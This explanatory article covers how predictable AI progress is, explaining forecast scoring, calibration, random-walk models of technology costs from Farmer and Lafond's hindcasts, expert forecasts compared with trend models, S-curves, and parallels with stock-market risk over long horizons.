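# How predictable near-term AI progress is, and how past AI forecasts have fared

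## Forecasts, benchmarks and how accuracy is scored

AI forecasting means predicting how capable artificial intelligence systems will be, when they will reach particular abilities, or what effects they will have. Academics, companies, research institutes and amateurs on public forecasting websites make these predictions, using methods such as fitting curves to past test results and polling experts. The forecasts that people can check soonest have a forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) of a few months to a few years. Many people in the field think the course of AI over several years is easier to predict than its next step, even though errors usually grow with the horizon. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary, much of it from weather forecasting.

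### What people forecast

Some forecasts are about a score on a set date, such as how well the best AI system will do on a given mathematics test next June. Others are about when a milestone will be reached, such as the first year in which an AI system performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both kinds of question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

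People also forecast a rate of progress, often as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A rate and a current level together imply a date for reaching a milestone, and that date depends heavily on the rate. If the best system scores 50% on a test and the milestone is 90%, the milestone is two years away at 20 points a year and four years away at 10.

AI's effects on the world are further from what a laboratory can measure. The 2022 tournament, for instance, included forecasts of the share of people in the labour force in rich countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when products use it and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to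 forecast the capability and economists the change. Two experts can therefore both be right if one predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most kinds of work) by 2030 and the other predicts no major effect on labour until 2045.

### Forms of forecast, and questions that can resolve

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a score of 72%, without indicating how far off the forecaster expects to be. An interval forecast gives a range and a confidence level, such as 90% confidence that the score will be between 60% and 85%. A probability forecast gives the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as a 30% chance that some system passes 80% by 31 December.

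To resolve a forecasting question is to settle it by a rule that its writer stated beforehand. The rule needs defined terms, a deadline, and a source that will exist at the deadline. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes forecasting questions. Under their instructions to it, "Will the two presidents meet?" needs a definition of a meeting, and "Will there be a war?" works better as a count of missiles fired within 24 hours. Even carefully written questions sometimes have to be annulled. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast public questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. When an expert resolved 100 of the automated questions by hand, three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because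 the permitted sources never published the figure.

Forecasting questions about AI are hard to word precisely. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, reports that a colleague knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even "computing operations per dollar" is ambiguous, because it depends on the numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. A question writer can specify all these details, but the forecast then applies only to that narrower definition.

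### Benchmarks, frontier scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems are scored. MMLU, introduced in 2020, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as depending on the AI system, the version of the test, the prompt or surrounding software, the amount of computing allowed for each answer, the grader and the date. A question about next year's score can have two defensible answers if it doesn't specify these conditions.

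The frontier score is the best score any AI system has reached on a measure by a given date. On an unchanged test it never falls, and it rises in steps because companies release new systems on particular days. A short-term forecast of a frontier score is therefore partly a forecast of release dates. If a strong model comes out on 2 January instead of 30 December, a year-end forecast can fail even though the forecaster judged the technology correctly.

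A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and Sarma and colleagues note that many later models clustered in the high 80s. Forecasting the score on a saturated benchmark is easy and nearly useless, which is one reason to consider what a forecaster predicted when judging their accuracy.

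### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 25%. If it happens, they score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.0625. Over many such events, 25% is the better forecast if more than 17.5% of them happen. The 10% and 25% forecasts are close to the averages that superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical tournaments) and subject experts, respectively, gave to four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

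Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If an event's real chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that worked this way. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that other scoring schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system. His original version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice today's values for yes-or-no events.

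Metaculus staff applied the Brier score to forecasts of a number by treating each forecast as a long list of yes-or-no claims ("the value will be below 60", "below 61" and so on) and averaging the scores.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is calibrated, about 30% of the events they put at 30% happen, and about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. Detecting overconfidence takes a series of forecasts. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

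A single miss usually can't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because even a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss a tenth of the time. Over ten independent intervals, a calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one miss, a 7% chance of three or more, and about a 1% chance of four or more, at which point suspicion is reasonable. A single miss is still some evidence, since it is five times as likely from a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only half the time. If a forecaster gave an event a probability of 0%, or one in a million, and it happens, that one event can be enough to show poor calibration.

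Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. A good record also needs probabilities that move towards 0% or 100% in the right cases, or narrow intervals that still contain the outcome as often as claimed.

### Accuracy compared with what?

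A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster showed skill.

On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.207 (lower is better), according to an analysis by the platform's staff. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, but that is a weak baseline. Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of Metaculus yes-or-no questions resolve "yes". If the AI questions did the same, answering 30% to each would have scored 0.21, about level with the crowd, though nobody knows that share in advance. On numeric AI questions the crowd's lead was wider, 0.096 against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, but that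 baseline is also easy to beat.

Low scores can mislead in the same way. Sempere cites a study in which experts' forecasts of slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead earned a Brier score of 0.07, which he calls not terrible. Someone who gave the same probability every time could earn that score if the events happened in between 7% and 8% of cases. Without the base rate, it is hard to tell whether the experts' forecasts showed any skill.

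The two baselines that matter most for AI are "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual participants in the 2022 tournament beat neither on the questions that had resolved. Sempere illustrates a weakness of the "no change" baseline with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, forecasters who said 0% have a better record than those who said 2%. Even afterwards, their Brier scores barely differ. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster accumulates 0.98 and the 0% forecaster 1.00. Track records are therefore a poor guide to who understood the risk of a rare break in a pattern.

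### Three meanings of "easier in the long run"

People who say that AI is easier to forecast over the long run may mean that they are more certain of the direction, or that they know the level or the date more precisely. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

A random walk with drift is a series that moves each period by a constant average step plus a random shock that is never undone. Suppose a measure of capability behaves this way, gaining about 10 points a year on average but sometimes falling. A reasonable 90% interval for its change might be −5 to +25 points after one year and +45 to +135 after nine. The direction is much more certain over nine years, because the interval excludes a fall, but the level is less certain, because the interval is three times as wide. The date when the measure will reach a given level is also less certain. At 10 points a year, an error of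 15 points corresponds to about a year and a half of progress, and an error of 45 points to about four and a half years. As a share of the wait, however, the error in the date falls from 150% to 50%.

A forecast can also be precise about the level but not the date, or the reverse. If the frontier score on a benchmark is 95%, it will be between 95% and 100% in five years. That is a very precise forecast of the level, but the score could pass 99% next spring or never. If something grows tenfold every year, a forecaster can be wrong about the level by a factor of ten and wrong about the date by only a year. Anyone who claims that the long run is predictable should therefore say which of the three they mean, and whether they count errors in years or as a share of the horizon.

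### Traps in reading a record

Most AI forecasting records are too short to rank forecasters. If events have a real chance of 70% and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%, the formula above gives the better one an average lead of 0.01 per question, but luck moves the gap on a single question by about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. In simulations reported in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, 100 questions revealed a significant difference less than half the time for at least one gap in skill. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes over 1,000 hard questions, though FutureSearch has built a system for producing such questions in bulk. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved when its organisers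 published their first assessment. Metaculus staff calculated that even if the Metaculus crowd had been perfectly calibrated on its 64 AI questions, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Correlated errors shrink these numbers further. If AI moves faster than expected one year, forecasts about mathematics, coding and reading tests tend to be wrong together, and a reader may count one surprise as three. A standard formula gives the effective number of questions as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their errors. Forty questions with a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. The data behind the forecasts also overlap. In Costa's audit of published evidence on AI progress, 73% of the quantitative results came from a single measurement programme.

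Selection can also make forecasting records misleading. If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and those are the people who attract attention. Sempere quotes the blogger Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that poor predictors often pick out a few hits to promote their next predictions. Critics can be just as selective with misses. The only real protection is to record forecasts beforehand and then score all of them.

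Deadlines also create a selection effect. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2026 but usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. Counting results before the deadline therefore overrepresents events that happened early, and makes cautious forecasters look worse than they may turn out to be.

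## Why a noisy trend is clearer over ten years than over one

Records of AI forecasts are still too short to show how errors grow with the forecast horizon. Price records for memory chips, solar panels and industrial chemicals go back decades, so researchers have used them to find out how far ahead a simple trend is useful. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled these prices as the random walk with drift described earlier and tested the model on thousands of forecasts. Over a longer period, the direction of change in this model becomes more certain, but the level becomes less certain.

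### A random walk instead of a line

Farmer and Lafond start from a general version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, the cost of any technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year, though the percentage differs between technologies. Logarithms turn a constant percentage into a constant step. If the natural logarithm of a price falls by 0.10, the price falls by about 10%. With y(t) as the log of the cost in year t, the model is

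y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average step per year, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is that year's random shock, with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. In the simplest version, the shocks in different years are independent. The same equation is a common first model of share prices.

Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the log costs instead:

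y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Both models have a trend of μ per year, but shocks have a lasting effect only in the random walk. There, the cost in year t is y(0) + μt plus the sum of every shock so far. In the regression, it is the trend line's value plus that year's shock. Suppose a shortage of raw materials pushes the price of solar panels 20% above its trend. Someone using the regression expects the price to return to the line next year, while someone using the random walk expects it to resume falling from the higher price.

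*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used straight lines to make its forecasts, including one for solar electricity. The solar data ended in 2009, after several years in which material shortages and other problems had raised costs, and the fitted line was well below the last observed price. The forecast for the following year therefore began with a sharp drop. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

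The regression also gives implausible error bars. If a forecaster knew the line exactly, the regression would make the cost in 20 years as predictable as next year's. In the random walk, uncertainty keeps growing even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

### Where the forecast error comes from

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the natural estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, leaving (y(t) − y(t − m))/m, so only the first and last costs matter. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. Subtracting it from the actual outcome gives

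error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has a variance of K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the mistake about the drift contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are also independent of each other, so the total is

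variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. These shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the horizon. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which produces a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the slope term is larger.

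The forecaster usually has to estimate the volatility, K, from the same m changes. When errors are measured relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is larger than it would be with a known K by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 33.

### Solar panels over one year and over ten

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 a year from 33 yearly changes ending in 2013. In a typical year, then, the shock is larger than the trend. Putting these numbers into the formula, and treating the errors as normally distributed, gives:

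| Years ahead | Expected change in log price | Standard error | Chance the price is higher than today | 90% range, as a share of today's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 26% | 70% to 116% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.36 | 8% | 34% to 110% |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.54 | 3% | 15% to 90% |
| 20 | −2.00 | 0.85 | 1% | 3% to 55% |

The expected fall in price is ten times as large over ten years as over one, but the standard error is only 3.6 times as large. The price is therefore quite likely to rise next year, but unlikely to be higher after a decade.

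The price itself becomes much harder to predict. The chance that it lands within a factor of 1.2 of the median forecast drops from 77% at one year to 26% at ten. A ten-year forecast is therefore more reliable for judging whether panels will be cheaper, but a one-year forecast is more reliable for budgeting.

### A short record limits long-run confidence

The chance of getting the direction right depends on the size of the trend relative to the error. Ignoring the sign of μ, this ratio is

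(μ/K) × √(τ/(1 + τ/m))

The ratio of the expected price change to the standard deviation of the forecast error rises with the horizon but never exceeds (μ/K)√m, where μ is the drift, K the volatility and m the number of years of data. For solar modules the limit is 3.8, high enough to make the direction nearly certain in the very long run. With the same drift and volatility but only five years of data, the limit is 1.5. The chance of a higher price would then be 27% after one year and 11% after ten, and it would never fall below about 7%. If the forecaster also had to estimate the volatility, that minimum would rise to about 10%.

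The limit also equals the number of standard errors between the estimated drift and zero, so a forecaster can't be more confident about the long-run direction than about whether there is a trend at all.

Taking measurements more often doesn't solve this problem. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so five years of weekly prices give no better an estimate of the drift than five years of annual prices, though they do give a better estimate of the volatility. This matters for AI because many AI measures cover only a few years, even when they include dozens of models.

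Faster progress doesn't necessarily make a trend much clearer, because faster-improving technologies also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This relationship keeps the ratio of drift to volatility below about 1.3, although individual technologies differ, and the ratio for transistors was about 2. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84, the fastest fall in the data, but its volatility was 0.83. With only 12 yearly changes as data, the model gives roughly a one-in-six chance that the cost would be higher after a year. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect in advance that volatility would rise with the rate of improvement. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

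### Testing the formula on past prices

A hindcast uses only the data available at a past date to forecast what came after it. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series of inflation-adjusted costs, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, for products from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five changes in cost and forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is very little data, but a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to check. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so they could compare errors across different products, such as milk and memory chips.

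The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if the yearly shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed for autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. The yearly changes therefore cancel each other less, which makes long-range errors larger. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the observed errors well across all horizons.

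For solar modules, this correction barely changes the one-year forecast, but over ten years it raises the standard error from 0.54 to 0.73 and the chance of a higher price from 3% to 8%. In their own example, Farmer and Lafond give about a 5% chance that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013. By the same formula, the median price in 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, compared with 82 cents in 2013, and the 90% range is roughly 3 to 82 cents. That range spans a factor of almost 30, even with 33 years of data and a steep downward trend in price.

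The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the forecast errors. When they averaged the autocorrelations estimated from the individual series, they got only 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. The higher value may partly make up for something the model omits, such as trends that speed up or slow down. They acknowledge that some of their series contain clear breaks in trend, which they did not model separately, and that the series are too short to settle whether the model is correct.

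There is some evidence that the trends were fairly stable. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank roughly as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If drifts had often changed, older data would have been misleading, so longer windows should have helped less. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to check.

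There is also less evidence than the number 6,391 suggests, because the forecasts overlap and long series contribute far more of them than short ones. By the paper's counting rule, the 79-year record for American milk accounts for 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating the whole exercise many times, and report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

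### The technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series, including crude oil, corn, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period. They decided what to drop by looking at each full series, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power couldn't have done this. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

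The hindcasts therefore show how well the past pace predicts the future pace for technologies that turned out to improve. They are much weaker evidence about whether a promising technology will keep improving. The 13 excluded series, about one in five of the original set, showed no significant improvement over their full length. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was more likely to be among them, so the remaining sample probably understates how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of the remaining 53 technologies at random, but that check doesn't cover the ones they had already excluded.

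The same kind of selection affects AI, since people tend to extrapolate measures that have already shown rapid progress. The results are also difficult to apply to AI because Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of a unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, and their method assumes that the unit stays the same. They regard even television sets as a poor fit, because the quality of televisions changed so much. It's much less clear what the constant unit of AI capability would be.

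### Moore's law and Wright's law

Under Moore's law, progress is a function of time. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aeroplanes, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A common interpretation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If progress follows Wright's law rather than Moore's, a government can speed it up by buying more of a product instead of having to wait.

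Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare Wright's law and Moore's law with four other rules on 62 technologies. One of these, Goddard's rule, links cost to annual production, as economies of scale would suggest. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright and Goddard, and a combination of Wright and Moore. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, and the combination of Wright and Goddard did worse at long ones. The combination of Wright and Moore fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A good fit with poor forecasts is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the noise in past data as well as the trend.

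Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and the log cost falls by 0.10 a year, cost falls by about 26% with every doubling. A fall of about 10% a year and a fall of about 26% per doubling then describe the same history, and they give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that rate. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that it holds closely in their data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar-sized error in the same direction.

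The rules would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or slowed down, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which would be more accurate. This is a serious gap when applying the results to AI. If spending and computing power grow exponentially, a chart of AI progress against time can look very regular without showing what would happen once that growth slowed.

Wright's law also requires a forecast of production and a decision about what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* finds that this decision matters for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even at the same learning rate, cost projections differ materially under different but defensible assumptions about whether experience spreads between designs and between regions. In the data that Nagy and colleagues used, though, differences in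 accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between forecasting rules.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Farmer co-authored all three hindcasting studies described so far, and he and Lafond took most of their data from the database that Nagy and colleagues had built. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The institute now plans to study the spread and performance of AI as well as energy technologies, which should eventually provide a more direct test.

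### Experts against simple models

Experts know about laboratory results, factory plans and laws that a price series doesn't yet reflect, so they ought to beat a trend line. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared 2019 costs with earlier expert forecasts and with the forecasts that versions of Moore's and Wright's laws would have produced from the data available at the time. The longest horizon was ten years.

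The simple models did better overall. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Despite being less accurate, the experts tended to be more confident, giving narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews that similarly found actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

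Both methods underestimated progress. The median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, CMCC's summary of the study. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces had changed the energy sector as a whole. If so, the five misses may largely share one cause. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general, since they could compare only a few related technologies over one period. In Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts, by contrast, progress was slightly slower than expected, so forecasters have no obvious correction to apply to every trend.

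Battery forecasts are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The trend fitted to those forecasts puts battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. The paper argues for extrapolating past learning rates instead, which gives $27 in 2050, though it is too early to check that forecast.

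Experts may do better when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, then used the cost records of similar technologies to turn the answers into a learning rate. When they checked the method against past costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. Forecasters can use this method when a technology is too new to have a useful price record of its own.

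### S-curves and plateaus forecast too early

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, but many kinds of growth do. The share of households with a telephone can't pass 100%. Forecasters often describe adoption with an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is

r × (1 − x/L)

where x is the current level, L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very beginning.

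Early data contain very little information about the ceiling. If r is 40% a year and a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate will be 38%. If the ceiling were twice as high, the growth rate would be 39%. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect a one-percentage-point difference in data that may fluctuate by far more from year to year.

Wagenvoort (2026) found in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, that standard fitting methods also tend to put the ceiling too low. This bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible, and the estimates vary widely. To correct for it, he simulates many data sets from a fitted curve, fits new curves to them, and measures how far their ceilings fall short of the original. He then raises the original estimate to compensate. The corrected curves for solar power and electric vehicles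 imply continued strong growth.

This bias is a reason to distrust early claims that growth is about to level off, particularly those based on fitting an S-curve to a few years of data. It doesn't justify assuming there is no ceiling, since the start of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential curve.

S-curves can be more useful when they draw on data from other technologies. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They used an S-curve that need not be symmetrical and based each forecast partly on the other technologies' histories. In backtests, their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at only 5% of its eventual level.

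That is an impressive result for such long horizons, but the sample again depends on hindsight, because every technology in it matured and a forecaster looking at a new one doesn't know whether it will. Forecasts for technologies still growing are also much less precise than "within a factor of two". For solar power in 2050, the median is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90% range is 18 to 290.

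## How far technology forecasting resembles financial forecasting

Farmer and Lafond fitted a random walk with drift to the prices of solar panels and memory chips. This is also the simplest standard model of a share index. Over a month, a share index's average gain is tiny compared with its usual fluctuations, so predictions of its direction are little better than chance. Over several decades, the gains add up faster than the fluctuations, and a loss becomes unlikely. If AI capability also follows a random walk with drift, a forecaster could reasonably be confident about the next ten years even while unsure about the next model release.

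The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long made a similar argument about computing, but he compares technology to a gas. Kurzweil (2006) points out that the overall properties of a gas are very predictable, even though nobody can predict the path of any one of its trillions of molecules. In The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he treats the price-performance of computing as predictable, but not which company or technical standard will win.

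The gas comparison works only if the projects are nearly independent, and AI projects share chips, research methods and investors. If the surprises in any two projects have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million projects still fluctuates 45% as much as a single project. Similarly, a share index averages out the luck of individual companies, but not the effect of a recession. Kurzweil also offered to forecast the cost of DNA sequencing, the most volatile technology in Farmer and Lafond's data.

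In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) comes closer to the language of markets, contrasting noisy swings in sentiment with steady improvement in AI systems. He thinks AI companies increase one input until the returns diminish, then find another. They have moved from predicting text to training on human feedback, and then to training for reasoning and giving models more time to think. The overall trend can stay steady as long as they keep finding new inputs, but Wiblin doesn't know whether they will find the next one.

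### The chance of a loss

Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, estimate that American share returns had a volatility of 17.18% a year after inflation between 1802 and 2007. The table shows the chance of a loss at that volatility for two illustrative average returns, measured in logarithms like the solar prices earlier. It assumes that the average is known and that returns in different years are independent and normally distributed.

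| Holding period | Chance of a loss at 6% a year | Chance of a loss at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 46% | 47% |
| 1 year | 36% | 41% |
| 5 years | 22% | 30% |
| 20 years | 6% | 15% |

The two averages are almost impossible to tell apart over a month, but the lower one more than doubles the chance of a loss over 20 years. As with solar panels, the final value is less certain over the longer period. At 6% a year, the 90% range for an investment is 0.8 to 1.4 times its starting value after one year, and 0.9 to 12 times after 20 years.

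Technology prices often have clearer trends than share prices. Shares with an average return of 6% have a ratio of drift to volatility of about 0.35, compared with 0.67 for solar modules. Nearly all of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's tests had a higher ratio than shares. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a statistically significant trend, and a technology with 15 yearly changes needed a ratio of about 0.35 to qualify. This rule would have excluded many technologies with trends as weak as the stock market's.

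### When the drift is uncertain

Many investors believe shares become less risky the longer they hold them. Jeremy Siegel's *Stocks for the Long Run* makes the classic case for this view. As Chicago Booth summarises it, shares have consistently beaten bonds over various 30-year periods since the early nineteenth century. The usual explanation is mean reversion. After prices fall, expected returns rise, which partly makes up for the fall and reduces the variance per year over long periods.

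Pastor and Stambaugh object that investors don't know the average return they are relying on. They start with a simple case in which returns are independent, the volatility σ is known, and the investor estimates the average from T years of data. The variance of the total return over k years is then

σ²(k + k²/T)

This is the same formula, with different letters, as the one for errors in technology cost forecasts, K²(τ + τ²/m). Dividing the investor's version by the horizon, k, gives a variance per year of σ²(1 + k/T), where T is the number of years of data. This rises with the horizon. With 206 years of data, the variance per year over 30 years is about one-seventh higher than it would be if the investor knew the average. With only five years of data, as for many AI measures, it is one-seventh higher at a horizon of about nine months and twice as high at five years.

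Shares can be riskier per year over long periods than over short ones and still be less likely to lose money. In the 6% example, uncertainty about the average raises the chance of a loss over 30 years from 2.8% to 3.7%, which is still far below the 36% chance over one year.

Pastor and Stambaugh then let the expected return change over time, which is more realistic. Mean reversion strongly reduces the long-run variance in this version, but several kinds of uncertainty more than offset it. The largest is uncertainty about future expected returns. Investors also can't observe today's expected return directly and don't know exactly how it changes. Pastor and Stambaugh find that the variance per year is 21% to 53% higher at 30 years than at one year.

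Other economists disagree about the result, and two centuries of prices haven't settled the question because the answer depends on what researchers assume about the drift. Several earlier studies found that long-run variance was lower even after allowing for uncertain parameters, but they assumed that observable predictors reveal the current expected return perfectly. According to *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011) found that possible future breaks in the market's behaviour significantly increase long-run variance. The conclusion can reverse again if a model rules out periods when investors expect shares to return less than safe assets.

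AI forecasters have much less data, and they may not be able to rely on mean reversion. Mean reversion makes shares safer over time, but in Farmer and Lafond's tests, a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. The average rate of progress may also change. Farmer and Lafond mention long-run studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential progress, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

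*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the median forecast for a trend nobody understands should be that it will last as long again as it already has. A five-year-old trend would then have an even chance of changing within five years and, by the usual formula behind this rule, a one-in-six chance of changing within a year. Someone who knows about planned data centres or a coming chip shortage can make a better forecast, but the rule shows how little confidence a short run of data justifies.

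Forecasters may hope to detect changes in the drift by watching other variables, but similar attempts in finance have had limited success. In 2008, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal reported that popular predictors of share returns, such as dividend yields, had mostly performed poorly on data that researchers hadn't used to fit them. An investor would generally have done better by forecasting the historical average. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied that many predictors did beat the average if forecasters ruled out implausible results, such as a negative expected premium for holding shares. The improvement was small, but they argued that investors could still benefit from it. An AI forecaster who uses investment or research activity to predict a change in pace should therefore check whether the method would have predicted past progress better than assuming that the trend would continue.

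### Traders and predictable changes

Short-term share prices are hard to predict partly because so many people try to predict them. If traders knew that an index would rise 10% next month, they would buy now, and most of the rise would happen immediately. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so only news should move them unexpectedly. Prices can still rise on average over the long run because investors want compensation for taking risk.

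Predictable patterns in technological improvement can last because nobody can trade them away this way. A company that expects better chips next year can postpone a purchase, but it can't buy next year's chips today. An autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's price change and the next. A forecaster who knew last year's shock could remove about 28% of the variance in next year's change. Traders would quickly exploit a pattern that strong in a share index.

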